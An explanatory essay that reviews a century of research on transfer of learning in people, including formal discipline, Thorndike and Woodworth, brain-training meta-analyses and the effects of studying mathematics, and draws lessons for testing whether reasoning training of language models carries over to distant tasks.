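Psychologists have studied transfer in people for more than a century. They began with formal discipline, the doctrine that difficult subjects such as Latin and geometry train the mind in general. The general-skill view of language models closely resembles this doctrine. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) traces the doctrine to Plato and notes that people still use it in policy debates to argue that schools should prioritize mathematics.

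Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practice a narrow skill and tested them on similar skills before and after. In one experiment, people practiced marking every word that contained both "e" and "s". In another, they estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess.

For all but one person, practice at estimating the areas of rectangles helped less with other shapes than with similar rectangles. Accuracy was uneven even within the practiced range. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimeters for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each area, one such gap could be due to chance, but four of the six sets of results contained too many for chance to explain.

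Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only through elements that two tasks share. The exception fits this explanation, because that person had noticed during practice that their guesses ran too low and made the same allowance for other shapes. The habit would presumably have worsened their guesses for any shape whose area they tended to overestimate. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' account of language models, a strategy learned on practice problems carries over to other tasks whether or not it suits them.

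The 1901 experiments didn't test whether training in one skill improves a very different one, such as whether marking words helps with mental arithmetic. Thorndike and Woodworth thought that everyday observation, supported by some preliminary experiments, had already answered that question.

### Nine ways for two tasks to differ

A century later, researchers still disagreed about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed a failure to say what "far" meant. One study might test a new subject on the same day and another the same subject a year later. They separated nine dimensions, three concerning what a person learns and six concerning where and when the person uses it. The last column extends their scheme to a language model that practices on the square-root problem and then writes the tenant's letter:

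| Dimension | An example of the difference in people | From the square-root problem to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | Testing roots, or checking any conclusion against the facts |
| Performance change | Faster work or better work | A correct answer, or a more persuasive letter |
| Memory demands | Using a skill when told to, or realizing that it applies | With or without a prompt to check the result |
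| Knowledge domain | Physics or history | Algebra or housing law |
| Physical context | School or home | No clear equivalent |
| Temporal context | The same day or a year later | Other training in between |
| Functional context | An exercise or a practical purpose | Winning a competition, or getting a boiler repaired |
| Social context | Alone or with other people | No reader to persuade, or a landlord |
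| Modality | Multiple choice or an essay | A formula, or a page of prose |

Memory demands are easy to overlook when testing models. GPT-5 inspected its finished documents when a prompt told it to but usually didn't otherwise. A test that included that prompt would show that the skill carries over to office work, but users who didn't know to ask for an inspection would rarely benefit.

Barnett and Ceci also argue that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. Their warning applies to the averages that follow, which combine many kinds of transfer distance.

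### What the control group does

Most of these studies report gains in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from person to person. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, use the formula

$$g = \frac{(T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})}{SD_{\text{before}}}\left(1-\frac{3}{4N-9}\right)$$

where $T$ and $C$ are the average scores of the trained and control groups and $N$ is the number of participants. The last factor corrects a slight upward bias in small samples.

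Suppose 20 children take a chess course, and their average score on a reasoning test rises from 50 to 56. The average for 20 children who don't take the course rises from 50 to 53, only because they have seen the test before. If the standard deviation is 10, the course appears to have produced a gain of about 0.29 standard deviations.

Those other children are a passive control group, because they only took the tests. An active control group also does something engaging and demanding, such as learning a card game. If that group's average rose to 55.5, the gain from chess would be only 0.05. Most of the apparent benefit would have come from things the two activities share, such as the excitement of trying something new or the children's belief that it will make them smarter.

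Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled studies of children and young adolescents. On tests of general ability and school subjects, the average gain was 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for exercises in working memory (holding information in mind while using it). A gain of 0.34 would move an average child to about the 63rd percentile. But the gains largely disappeared in studies with active controls:

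| Training and what the test measured | Gain over passive controls | Gain over active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music, general ability and school subjects | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, general ability and school subjects | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

(Only one chess study had an active control group, and its gain was 0.10.)

The bottom row shows that some gains remain even with an active control group. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks whatever the control group did. *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024) found a smaller gain on such tasks, 0.18, which was also about the same with both kinds of control group.

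The two columns come mostly from different studies, and researchers who use active controls may be more careful in other ways. The trial in *Working memory training in healthy young adults* avoids this problem by randomly assigning adults to six weeks of working-memory training, mental-speed training, or no training. Scores on several tests rose by similar amounts in all three groups. Since neither trained group improved more than the untrained group, a benefit from speed training can't explain why working-memory training showed no advantage over it.

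### How quickly the gains fade

*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications and found no convincing improvement over active controls in verbal or nonverbal ability, reading or arithmetic. According to the summary in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, the gain was about 0.8 on the practiced or very similar tasks, 0.3 on other working-memory tasks and under 0.1 on tests unlike the training. *Working memory training in typically developing children* likewise reports that gains on memory tasks were proportional to the test's similarity to the training.

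Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also checked whether studies with larger improvements in working memory had larger improvements on other measures, and found no relation. Such a relation would be expected if better working memory had caused the other improvements.

Sala and colleagues combined meta-analyses of several kinds of training, covering nearly 22,000 participants. When they counted only comparisons with active controls and corrected for publication bias, the average far transfer was zero, with no real variation between types of training or age groups. Publication bias occurs because studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published. One way to correct for it is to plot each study's result against its standard error and estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. For older adults, with one unusual study excluded, a correction of this kind lowered the gain on memory tasks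 from 0.26 to 0.16.

Small samples make this bias worse. The typical study had about 20 people in each group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit is at least 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations with the same probability would take about 175 people per group. A small study that finds a significant benefit has therefore probably overestimated it.

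*Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?* (Simons, Boot and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the published studies that leading brain-training companies cited as evidence for their products. It found extensive evidence that training improved performance on the practiced tasks, less evidence of improvement on closely related tasks, and little evidence of improvement on distant tasks or in everyday life. No study met all of the review's standards for good practice. The companies presumably chose the studies that best supported their claims, so a broader selection probably wouldn't have provided stronger evidence.

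### Evidence for wider benefits

Bigand and Tillmann (2022) dispute that far transfer is close to zero. In *Near and far transfer*, they reanalyzed Sala and Gobet's later study of music and got an average gain of 0.234. They say the original analysis left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active control groups. If so, the comparison was unfair to music, but a figure that includes near transfer isn't a measure of far transfer.

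Au, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2016) titled their defense of working-memory training *There is no convincing evidence that working memory training is NOT effective*. They have a point, because weak evidence for a benefit doesn't prove that there is none. The gain of 0.05 in the table has a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.15, so a small benefit remains possible, but it would hardly justify the training.

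Results from graduate education are more encouraging. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found that training in psychology and medicine improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday problems, but training in chemistry did not. Psychologists and doctors regularly work with uncertain evidence about people, so their training has more in common with those problems. This result fits the idea that transfer depends on shared elements better than the idea that studying any difficult subject improves reasoning in general.

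Selection could explain part of such a result, because students who choose psychology may already be more interested in statistics than students who choose chemistry. Testing the same students at the start and end of their studies accounts for initial differences, but one group might have improved faster whatever they studied.

Attridge and Inglis followed students who chose to continue with mathematics and others who chose English literature. They tested conditional reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from rules of the form "if P, then Q". Suppose the rule is "if the landlord has read the letter, he has called a plumber." A person might draw four inferences:

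| What the person knows | Inference | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| He has read the letter | He has called a plumber | Yes |
| He hasn't called a plumber | He hasn't read the letter | Yes |
| He hasn't read the letter | He hasn't called a plumber | No |
| He has called a plumber | He has read the letter | No |

The mathematics students' reasoning changed more than the literature students', although nobody had taught them conditional logic. But they moved toward what psychologists call the defective conditional, in which the rule is irrelevant if the landlord hasn't read the letter. People who understand the rule this way tend to accept only the first inference.

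*Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (2020) describes the same mixed pattern in a series of studies by Inglis, Simpson and colleagues. Mathematics students became better at rejecting the two invalid inferences, but English students of mathematics also became less likely to accept the valid one in the second row. A test with only invalid inferences would have shown a clear improvement. On stories about other people's beliefs, more reasoning similarly made o3-mini better at spotting false beliefs but worse at recognizing true ones.

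The studies in that series controlled for students' intelligence and thinking style before the course, and followed some students for up to two years. This weakens selection as an explanation but doesn't rule it out, because students who choose mathematics might have developed the same way without the course.

Selection is a much bigger problem when researchers compare people who already have different skills. Sala and Gobet report that chess players score half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of cognitive ability, yet there is little evidence that learning chess raises those scores. The gap probably exists because people who do well on such tests are more likely to take up chess and stick with it.

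Learning to program is the closest human counterpart to training a model on code. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros found in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (2019) that it improved performance on distant tasks as well as similar ones. The benefit was larger when the control group had no comparable teaching, so part of it may come from being taught anything new. When pupils choose to take a programming course, selection may also add to the apparent benefit.

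### What carries over to language models

The control group matters just as much in studies of models. Many of these studies use the untrained base model as a passive control, comparing it with a copy that received the training. A model has no expectations about its training, but almost any training can improve its performance, so a copy trained with random rewards serves as a kind of placebo group.

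Studies of models could also test at several distances from the trained task. The fall from 0.8 to 0.3 to under 0.1 in working-memory studies is more informative than a single average. For mathematics training, the tests might run from new algebra problems to physics, then to a legal question with a fixed answer, then to legal advice. Researchers should choose this order before they see the scores, then check whether the training runs that improved most in mathematics also improved most on the later tests.

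The final measure should also be independent of the training. Working-memory training looks very effective if the test is nearly the same as the exercise. A model judge that shares the reward model's preferences could overstate improvement in the same way.

The size of the effects in humans is a much less reliable guide to their size in models. One reason, inferred from how models work rather than from the human studies, is that mathematics training changes the same weights a model uses to write letters, so it could help or harm distant tasks more than it does in people. Huan and colleagues' model, for example, became much worse at following instructions after imitating long mathematics solutions. In Sala and Gobet's analysis of human studies, the largest average loss was 0.07 standard deviations, in literacy after music lessons, and even that could be due to chance.

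A model has also read far more than any person before reasoning training begins, which may be why practice on logic puzzles improved one model's mathematics. A child in a chess class doesn't have years of unused mathematics to draw on. Transfer by bringing out existing knowledge should therefore be more common in models than in people, although it might not improve judgment on questions where the model already uses what it knows.

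The amount and kind of practice differ too. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* mentions working-memory training that lasted 10 or 12 hours, and expresses doubt that so little practice could change a broad and stable ability. Huan and colleagues' model learned from more than a million of its own responses. Working-memory exercises are meant to enlarge a mental capacity, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to change which strategies a model uses. For that reason, the studies of mathematics students, which found both gains and losses, are probably a closer comparison.

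Gains in children and in models are also measured in different units. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations is a child's progress relative to the variation among children. A model's gain of ten percentage points is the number of additional correct answers per hundred questions, and there is no obvious population of models to compare it with.

Dwarkesh Patel argues that companies wouldn't need so many practice environments if models generalized the way people do. But in human studies, people don't transfer skills to distant tasks very well either, which complicates his argument. His example of a worker who learns to recognize cells in a new laboratory is about learning a new task quickly, with instruction on the job. Human weaknesses also don't reliably predict those of models. Liu and colleagues found that deliberation clearly harmed models on only some of the tasks where it harms people.

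Thorndike and Woodworth noted that practicing one skill might not immediately improve another but could still help a person learn it faster, and that their experiments didn't test this. Similarly, practicing mathematics might not immediately improve a model's ability to write letters but could help it learn to write them faster.
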